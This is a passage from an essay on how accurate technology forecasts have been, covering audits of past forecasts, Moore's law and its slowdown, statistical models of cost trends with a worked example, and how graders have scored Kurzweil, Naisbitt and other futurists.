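Fye and colleagues examined timing directly in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), comparing forecasts from many sources to find out which of nine attributes affected accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces the work to a 2012 study that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense.

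Each forecast gave a year for a particular event. It counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 38–39% of forecasts with lead times of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those with longer lead times did, even though the margin grew with the lead time.

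Only the forecasting method and the lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend to data, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts' judgements were best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

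A study of military technology forecasts gave a much more favourable result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from five works published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Most were for 2020. Ten senior scientists who worked for the US Army graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 assessments. The average was 0.76.

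The lead times were longer than in the study by Fye and colleagues, but the test was easier. A forecast received full marks if any developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use. How early the technology had arrived and how many armies used it did not affect the score. The two results are therefore compatible. Forecasters can often identify technologies that will exist in a few decades, but they rarely get the date right.

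Some of Kott and Perconti's choices also affect the score. They left out vague forecasts and removed qualifications, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". Their list includes contradictory forecasts from different works, for instance that electromagnetic guns will operate on an aircraft and that they will not be available on air or ground platforms. At least one forecast in such a pair must fail, and the other will usually succeed. They did not count important technologies that all five works missed, although they acknowledge that these omissions can hurt an army just as badly.

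Still, the gap Albright found appeared again. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technologies, such as vehicles, weapons and armour, averaged 0.65. If a grade of at least 0.5 counts as correct, the hit rates were 95% and 70%, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But these forecasts came from the 1990s, when computing was still improving rapidly, so they are weaker evidence about whether such a trend can end than forecasts from a different era would be.

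### The grader matters

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that he could learn little from the three audits. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Vague items, such as "new techniques" for keeping fit, also caused the most disagreement on Albright's panel.

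Muehlhauser also points out that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often had little incentive to be accurate because nobody planned to check. Most forecasts also lack a baseline. For example, nobody asked a group of ordinary experts in 1967 what they thought of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so it is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. Muehlhauser commissioned a larger study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which aimed to check at least 400 forecasts, but he found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

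These problems leave a lot to the grader's discretion, and futurists tend to be generous when they grade their own forecasts. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) assessed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in the 1990s. He rated 66% as "on track" and compared this with the 68% hit rate that Edward Cornish, the longtime editor of *The Futurist*, had found for 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue of that magazine. But Cornish graded forecasts after 30 years, while Hines was judging progress towards a date 16 years away, and only four of his 107 forecasts had already come true.

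More than a dozen other professional futurists graded the same 107 forecasts and gave them an average of 3.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.05 from Hines. Some of his "on track" ratings now look very generous, because 2025 ended without a global currency and nobody was harvesting Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions. He was right to rate AI as an aid to professionals "on track", which his team had placed among its less probable forecasts.

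Hines later noticed that Albright's panel had given a much lower score than futurists usually gave themselves, and graded Kahn and Wiener's list himself, using deliberately strict standards. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, close to the panel's result. He judged that another 25% had come close, and counting those as successes would have raised the hit rate to 74%. Graders can disagree far more than Hines and the panel did. Ray Kurzweil claimed 86% accuracy for his predictions, while Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gave a list of them 7%.

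## Moore's law and the statistics of steady technological trends

Most of the computing items on Kahn and Wiener's list came true, but none included a growth rate. Moore's law does, and chipmakers have about sixty years of figures to compare with it. Researchers have also studied the costs of dozens of other technologies, from transistors to beer, to find out how far ahead a forecaster can rely on a steady rate.

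### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

In 1965 Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which hold many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but beyond some point so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

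Moore extrapolated that figure from a trend. The number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following ten years. Moore had forecast ten, or growth of about a thousandfold, so he was too high by only a factor of two.

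Ten years later Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, revised the rate in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer design, which packed components closer together and wasted less of the chip on wiring and insulation. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the old pace. But designers had nearly run out of wasted space, and he thought they could gain another factor of four at most. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

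His own figures support this. Larger chips and finer lines together produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, which is a doubling about every 21 months.

Moore also forecast chips with several million components within ten years. The one-megabit memory chip, which Burrus's newsletter reported on in 1985, used a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, so it held about two million components. Extending the yearly doubling from 1975 would have given about 67 million. Moore's forecast was much closer because he knew what had caused the growth and which of the causes was running out.

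The quantity that "Moore's law" describes has changed over time. In 1965 Moore counted components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, in 1975 he counted them on the most complex chips for sale, and most people now count transistors. The doubling time varies too. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a joint plan by the chip industries of five regions, gives it as 18 months. Over ten years, a quantity grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 12 months, 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every 24 months.

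### Transistor counts and clock speeds

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, according to *CPU DB*, an article about an open database of processors. IEEE's *Exponential Computer-performance Scaling* reports more than 50 billion transistors in recent server processors. That is about 24 doublings in roughly five decades, close to Moore's revised rate.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, also grew exponentially for decades. But Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* dates the end of that trend to 2004. Transistor counts kept rising because chipmakers began putting several processor cores on each chip.

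Both trends had depended on smaller transistors. According to Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, every two or three years the number of transistors on a chip doubled, while the number of times they could switch on a given amount of energy rose 2.8-fold. A chip with twice as many transistors could therefore run 1.4 times as fast on the same power. More recently, energy efficiency has only doubled each time. The additional transistors use up that gain, so a faster clock would need more power and produce more heat.

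Moore expected in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area, and this held for about four decades. Engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling, after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. IEEE dates its breakdown to around 2005, when the insulating layers inside transistors had become so thin that current leaked through them.

The industry's planners did not foresee the break. In 2001 the industry's roadmap, ITRS, projected clock speeds of 11.5 gigahertz in 2010 and 28.8 gigahertz in 2016. Ordinary desktop processors ran at about 4 gigahertz in 2016, roughly a seventh of the projected speed. The planners did not cut their long-range forecast for clock speed growth to about 8% a year until 2007. By then Ray Kurzweil, who extends Moore's law to information technology in general, had used the roadmap's figures for 2001 to 2016 in his chart *Microprocessor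 Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*.

The 2001 roadmap drew on specialists with excellent data, yet it was too optimistic about one measure of a chip and too pessimistic about another. It projected that the number of transistors per processor would double only every three years after 2001, but the number grew faster than that.

Before 2004, a program that worked through its steps one after another ran faster on each new generation of chips. Afterwards, programmers often had to split the work between several cores to get much benefit from the extra transistors. A forecast that "processing power will keep growing exponentially" would therefore have been right for some programs and wrong for others.

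Other measures slowed at different times. Manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of memory chips every three years for about two decades, equivalent to doubling it every 18 months. Rieber gives the doubling time as two years from 1998 and four years from 2006 to 2010. But the number of computations per dollar was still growing exponentially when Rieber compared the trends. According to TechInsights' *History of the Microprocessor, Part 3*, by 2012 the cost of a transistor was no longer falling as fast as Moore had predicted.

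Transistor counts are now falling behind as well. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, concludes from a new database of processors up to 2025 that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". In *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones measures density by the smallest area a transistor can occupy. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002, but growth has slowed markedly since 2020. Jones considers the law finished in its strict sense, although computing power is still increasing through specialised chips, better packaging and software.

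The names of chip generations make some of this slowdown harder to see. No part of a transistor in a "2 nanometre" chip is that size, and Soft Machines calls the number a marketing device. Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, plans a "0.3 nanometre" generation by 2038, a length less than the width of two silicon atoms. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that Imec has also redefined Moore's law because cell size now matters more for density.

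### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested whether steady rates are useful for forecasting technologies in general. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. The average rates varied widely. Costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar modules and 3% for Japanese beer.

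Their model is a random walk with drift in the logarithm of cost:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, its average change per year. The term n(t) is that year's shock, a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation K. Without shocks, the cost would change by the same percentage every year, which is the generalised form of Moore's law.

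In a random walk, each change starts from the latest price, so the effect of a shock persists. An analyst could instead fit a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and treat each year's deviation from it as temporary, but the history of hard drives suggests this may be a mistake. Floods in Thailand destroyed several hard-drive factories in October 2011, after the cost of storage had fallen exponentially for about 30 years. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat in the years Rieber covers. An analyst using the fitted line would have expected them to return to it.

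Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, forecasting from old data without using later figures. They took six consecutive years of costs for one technology, calculated the average yearly change, and extended it to every later year in the series. They moved forward one year and repeated the procedure. This produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

A 20% forecast error is large for beer but small for DNA sequencing, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the standard deviation of that technology's recent yearly changes. The scaled errors grew with lead time at about the rate the model predicted. But the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, because good years tended to follow good years and bad years to follow bad. A version of the model with correlated shocks matched the errors well.

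The forecasts had no significant bias at lead times of up to 11 years. At longer lead times, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although fewer technologies had enough data to test this. Using more past data made the forecasts more accurate, up to the maximum of 17 years tested in the main comparison. Older data therefore helped predict the future, and breaks in trends were not common or large enough to make extrapolation useless.

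### Why errors grow

A forecast from this model can go wrong in two ways. First, new shocks arrive after the forecast. They partly cancel out, but the cost keeps drifting away from its expected path. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks have a variance of τK².

Second, the forecaster may misestimate the trend. A few lucky years in the data, for example, make progress look faster than it is. An estimate based on m yearly changes has variance K²/m. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large and adds τ²K²/m to the variance.

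The shocks in the old data are independent of those still to come, so the two variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m). The two terms are equal when the lead time τ equals the number of past changes m. At longer lead times, error in the estimated trend adds more to the variance than the new shocks do.

A forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error takes this into account:

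E[(ε/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here ε is the forecast error in logarithms and K̂ is the estimate of K. The formula applies only when there are more than three yearly changes. With five changes, the first factor is 2, so uncertainty about K doubles the expected squared error, but with 16 changes it adds only 15%.

### A worked example

If a quantity has doubled every year on average, and its yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms, it would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.7 in a typical year. Fast-moving technologies often vary this much. Farmer and Lafond found a standard deviation of 0.24 for transistors and 0.32 for hard drives.

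A forecaster with six years of data wants to know how much the quantity will grow in the next five years. Six yearly figures contain five changes, so m is 5 and τ is also 5. The calculation, treating the 0.3 as known, is:

0.3² × (5 + 25/5) = 0.9

The square root of 0.9 is about 0.95, and e^0.95 is about 2.6, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. The central forecast is 32-fold growth, with a one-standard-deviation range from 12-fold to 83-fold. The table shows how the range depends on the assumptions.

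| Data and assumptions | One standard deviation below | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|
| True trend known exactly | 16-fold | 63-fold |
| Seven years of data | 13-fold | 79-fold |
| Six years of data | 12-fold | 83-fold |
| Six years of data, correlated shocks | 10-fold | 107-fold |
| Six years of data, 0.3 estimated from them (full formula) | 8-fold | 122-fold |

Even if the trend is known perfectly, the high end is four times the low end. With the full formula, it is almost fifteen times the low end. Price series for AI systems cover only a few years, so forecasters who use them are closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

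The direction is much more certain. Under the assumptions in the last row, the chance of no growth over the five years is only about 1%. A forecaster could reasonably call growth a near-certainty, but a company that planned for exactly 32-fold growth would take a considerable risk. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is 1,024-fold growth, but the range runs from about 200-fold to 5,300-fold even if the 0.3 is known.

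These ranges assume that the process behind the past data will continue, so they don't account for a ceiling. Growth hardly varies across the first six yearly figures of the earlier logistic curve, which had a ceiling of 1,000. The full formula therefore gives a very narrow range for year 10, from about 940 to 990, but the true value is 506.

### Time or production?

Moore's law describes progress over time. In 1936, after studying aircraft production, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed a law based on experience instead. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. This may happen because workers and engineers learn from making more units, though larger factories and research can produce the same pattern.

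Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared Moore's law and Wright's law by hindcasting the costs of 51 technologies, nearly all of those in Farmer and Lafond's study. They gave Wright's law the actual production figures for the future years, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, it was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and most of the improvement came at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts to compare.

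The two laws give similar results because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. Cumulative production grew even more smoothly, since a single bad year hardly affects the total. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a forecaster can predict prices from either the number of doublings or the number of years. For example, cumulative production of solar modules grew by about 37% a year, and the price fell by 23% with each doubling. These rates imply that the price fell by about 11% a year, which matches the actual decline.

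If production grew more slowly, Moore's law would still predict the same yearly fall in cost, but Wright's law would predict a slower one. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology needs to know whether producing more of it lowers its cost. Lafond and colleagues point out that they cannot determine this from their data, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which may be harder to forecast than cost. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels would generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024, solar panels supplied about 7% of electricity and a much smaller share of all energy. The extrapolation was far too high, and the agency's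 scenario now looks too low. Farmer and Lafond gave no error range for this extrapolation and warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth.

### The technologies that dropped out

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies from their analysis, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, because the data did not show a significant improvement. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they used each technology's full record to decide which ones to keep, which a forecaster at the start of the record could not have done.

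Someone in 1960 who expected both solar and nuclear power to become steadily cheaper would have been right only about solar. Both technologies were new in the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, while nuclear electricity in the United States had become two or three times as expensive. For decades, experts had underestimated the future cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three.

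Technologies with long records are also a selected group, because people seldom collect decades of prices for a product that failed early. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from earlier studies of experience curves and warn of a "strong sample bias".

The sample also includes few computing technologies. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and only four as hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and end by then. The price of oil, a raw material for many of these chemicals, roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so longer series might have produced much larger forecast errors.

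Even in computing, a single growth rate does not fit very long periods. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six series on data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century, and could reject constant exponential growth in all six. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computers improved superexponentially over such periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less.

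### Research effort and industry roadmaps

A steady trend can hide a rapidly growing effort to maintain it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that doubling chip density every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They calculated the number of researchers from companies' research spending and the wages of skilled workers. If progress is proportional to research effort, a workforce of the original size would now need about 36 years for each doubling.

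The equipment has also become more expensive. The newest machines for printing circuits onto silicon use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company makes them. They cost more than $100 million each, according to Soft Machines. Moore's law lasted because companies kept deciding that the next generation of chips would repay these costs, so it was never a hard trend by Burrus's definition.

Moore's law may also have been partly self-fulfilling, because companies planned around it. A new generation of chips needs machines, materials and design software from many companies, and a supplier can lose money if its product is ready years before the others. A shared timetable reduces that risk. The American chip industry published its first joint roadmap in 1992, and other regions joined in 1998. The 2001 edition says it was compiled "in the spirit of a challenge", by working out what the industry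 would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. It marks in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet and warns that treating every number as certain would be a serious mistake.

The people who could make Moore's law come true were using it as a plan, so its long success is weaker evidence that forecasters can predict a technology from the outside. The failed clock-speed figures are also somewhat less embarrassing as forecasts, because they were partly targets.

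But planning cannot explain the whole trend. Chips had been improving exponentially for about three decades before the first joint roadmap, although individual companies may already have used Moore's law as a target. The roadmap did not guarantee that the industry would meet its goals. The 2001 edition also scheduled a move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across for 2013, but chipmakers still use 300-millimetre wafers.

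## Ray Kurzweil, John Naisbitt and the scoring of popular futurists

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early reading machines for blind people, argues that Moore's law is part of a longer exponential trend in computing that began decades before the chip and will continue after chips stop improving. He has published hundreds of dated predictions based on this theory, and several people have scored them.

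### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, builds the theory from four premises:

1. Each technology, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve. It improves exponentially until engineers have used up its potential.
2. As one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over.
3. Growth across the whole chain of paradigms therefore stays exponential.
4. Progress feeds back into itself. Engineers use the best current tools to build the next ones, and a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money for improving it. The growth rate therefore rises too.

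Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He found that the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001. He expected computing to keep growing after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

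Kurzweil then extends the argument from computers to progress in general. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure is right only if the rate reached at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. A bigger problem is that no one can measure a "year of progress".

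The theory leads to what Kurzweil calls the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. He dates it to 2045. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he treats his law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, not just likely, which makes it very similar to one of Burrus's hard trends.

### Why should there always be a successor?

The physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis accepts that technologies follow one another in a chain of S-curves, but he argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the chain itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the total number discovered also followed an S-curve.

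Modis also estimated how much growth remains once an exponential trend starts to seriously affect society. He examined American oil production, Moore's law and world population, and concluded that each had reached at least 7% of its ceiling by that point. That would leave room for at most 14-fold growth, far too little for a Singularity.

In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says that his law covers only the capacity and price-performance of information technologies, so Modis's other examples, such as car accidents and AIDS deaths, are irrelevant. He says that even the number of transistors on a chip belongs to a single paradigm, and that the right measure is calculations per second per dollar, which had grown for more than a century without slowing. According to Kurzweil, one computing paradigm had already replaced another at least four times, and he calculated that the laws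 of physics allowed a further trillions-fold improvement.

This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2001, when he wrote that exponential growth was "a feature of any evolutionary process". It is easier to defend, but its scope is flexible. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that the law does not apply to men's shavers because they are "not (yet)" an information technology. A defender of the law could use the same reasoning to exclude any technology that fails to improve.

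Kurzweil says new paradigms arrive because the exhaustion of the old one creates "research pressure" to find a replacement. Pressure makes a replacement more likely, but it cannot guarantee that a practical one exists. Chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to keep raising clock speeds after 2004, and they found nothing that restored the old growth rate. Kurzweil also expected three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes to be common by 2019, but chipmakers still use silicon. Computing has kept improving partly because engineers found other ways to get more from silicon, so his general expectation of progress was more accurate than his prediction of which technology would come next.

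Modis's ceilings have not held up well either. In 2012 he thought the number of transistors on a processor could rise at most eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor, his latest data point, had about 3 billion, and recent server processors have more than 50 billion. He also put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of Americans and about 67% of people in the European Union, but use is now above 90% in both places. Modis may be right that every exponential trend ends, but his method did not reliably predict when.

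### Choosing the milestones of history

Kurzweil relies on lists of milestones to support his claim that history as a whole is accelerating. A central chart in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses data that Modis had collected from 15 timelines, running from the Big Bang to the internet. Modis acknowledged that he added the dates to one timeline himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a biology professor had written a third as a class assignment.

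Modis grouped 302 events into 28 milestones and assumed that all 28 were equally important. He then calculated how much change each one brought:

change = importance ÷ time until the next milestone

Because importance is constant, this formula measures only how close together the milestones are. Any list with fewer old events than recent ones will show accelerating change. People remember recent events better, and Modis acknowledges that this alone could explain the pattern.

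The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised a similar objection in *Postscript Re* (2000), asking whether Kurzweil's trends merely connected an arbitrary selection of dots. Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the trends became clearer as he added more machines, and that no calculator from 1901 could compete with a device from 2001. This is a good answer for computers, which have a measurable speed and price, but not for a list that gives the printing press the same weight as the origin of life.

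The milestones gave Modis a forecast he could check. If change was growing exponentially, the next milestone would come in 2009, four more would follow by 2021, and change would become infinite soon afterwards. If it was following an S-curve, the next milestone would come in 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone.

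The exponential forecast was badly wrong. It predicted five milestones before the end of 2021, and by Modis's count none of them occurred. The S-curve came closer, but its date was ten years too late. This is a weak test of either curve, however, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. For the 2025 study he also added 25 milestones suggested by ChatGPT, after checking and editing them.

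### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's dated predictions are easier to test. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He later counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. He combined the first two groups to claim 86% accuracy.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to check the same material. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided it into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings.

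In 2020 another 34 volunteers assessed 105 predictions for 2019. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to ignore how trivial or specific a prediction was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true.

| Grader | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or only a few years late | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
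| Armstrong's second group | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | Luu's own judgement | 7% |

Lateness explains only a small part of the gap. Kurzweil rated 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years, and he says he was predicting decades, not exact years. Without those 12, his score would still be 78%.

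Vague wording explains more of the score Kurzweil gave himself. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009, and he counts this as correct partly because people carried phones in their shirt pockets. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He counts this as correct because makers of image sensors and some other components used them, although he quotes a forecast that one leading type would have only 6% of the chip market by 2015. Most readers in 1999 would probably have taken both predictions to mean more than this.

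Some of the disagreement may come from volunteers' mistakes. Kurzweil predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye, and the US Army was using them by 2009. A volunteer who had never heard of these displays could easily have marked the prediction false.

The way a grader divides up the text also changes the score. Kurzweil forecast "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which makes a failed forecast look half right. Grading whole paragraphs instead can lower the score. If a forecaster has an independent 80% chance of being right on each statement, a paragraph of four statements will be entirely right only 41% of the time.

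The predictions are also not independent, because many rely on the same assumptions about the speed and size of computers. One wrong assumption can make a whole group of them false. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 included several about virtual reality so convincing that people could touch each other at a distance. All the volunteers who rated the prediction that this technology would be widely available marked it false.

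Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He considered even a score of 30% far better than chance for predictions this specific, though nobody has calculated what score chance would produce. The lower score for 2019 suggests that Kurzweil expected change to come too fast, since an error in a growth rate compounds over time. But his predictions for 2019 were also bolder, which could also explain the lower score.

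### *Megatrends* and the safety of vague forecasts

John Naisbitt, an American business consultant, wrote the best-known trend book for managers, *Megatrends* (1982). It sold millions of copies and described ten large shifts in American society. Naisbitt expected information work to replace industrial work, a world economy to replace separate national ones, and networks to replace hierarchies.

Computers were central to the first of these shifts, because they would speed up the creation and exchange of information. But Naisbitt thought people would respond to each new technology by seeking more human contact, which he called "high tech/high touch". He therefore doubted that many employees would want to work from home all the time. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019, but a pandemic that neither man had forecast made it true for many office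 workers a few months later.

For evidence, Naisbitt measured how much space newspapers gave to different subjects, reasoning that the total space for news was fixed, so a new subject had to push out an old one. Luu is sceptical, since newspapers can change their length and editors can change their priorities without any similar change in society. Even a perfect count would measure only what people were paying attention to at the time, so Naisbitt still had to assume that the trend would continue.

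Luu found Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. The chapter on the information society looks good in hindsight, while the one on high tech and high touch is mixed. Naisbitt's forecasts did better on general direction than those of most other futurists Luu reviewed, but the one concrete prediction Luu found was wrong. A manager who read *Megatrends* in 1982 would have learned that computers would matter more, but not how fast they would improve or when to buy them.

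### Are futurists bad at forecasting?

Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing only good or bad examples. None had a good record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998). Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, but he wrongly predicted that people would respond by having many of them in their homes by 2005.

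Luu blames a habit of applying one big idea to every subject without knowing much about any of them. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. People's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking as they aged. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for passing the one-year mark to 2029.

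Forecasters with deep knowledge of a field did much better in Luu's review. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, and Microsoft's early leaders were very accurate about which technologies would matter. But Luu picked these people from memory, knowing they had done well, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of expertise. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

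Luu was partly responding to *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), a more favourable review by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy. For the review, the firm Arb Research collected predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers and scored those made at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. On the predictions that Arb considered difficult, Clarke got 58% right and Heinlein got one out of 17.

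These percentages leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses. Counting them as failures would lower Asimov's score to 35% and Clarke's to 40%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the author's average lead time, which makes the results weak evidence about timing.

Karnofsky nevertheless considers a hit rate of 40–50% respectable for detailed, non-obvious predictions, and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He argues that many past forecasters were overconfident but had some foresight. His disagreement with Luu is partly about how the forecasts will be used. A government may reasonably prepare for a disaster that has a 40% chance of happening, but a company will often lose money if it treats such odds as a certainty. Neither review supports Kurzweil's claim to be 86% accurate, or the idea that popular futurists can identify certainties.

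### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's most important prediction has not reached its deadline. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly forecast that AI will match people at everything they can do by 2029. In *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), the AI pioneer John McCarthy objected to giving any date. He thought human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, which might take five years or 500. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AI was less likely than Kurzweil's admirers supposed, even a century ahead.

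The date was an outlier then, but as of late 2026 it falls within the range that many AI researchers give. Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping to it through decades when most experts thought it far too early. His record on other predictions is a reason to expect some delay, though it is weak evidence compared with AI's recent progress.

Graders may still disagree in 2029, because "everything" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Kurzweil has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass a Turing test by then, which is a narrower forecast and easier to score. In this test, judges converse with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. A computer could pass without being able to do every human job.

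If Kurzweil's date of 2029 proves accurate, that would be better evidence for his forecasts of cheap computing than for his account of how people would turn it into intelligence. In his reply to Modis, he said his main thesis was that scientists were making exponential progress in working out the brain's methods, which engineers would then copy in intelligent machines. He was right that neural networks would become important, but engineers built today's leading models mostly by training them on huge amounts of text, without a detailed understanding of the brain.

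## Two earlier booms: expert systems in the 1980s and internet traffic in the 1990s

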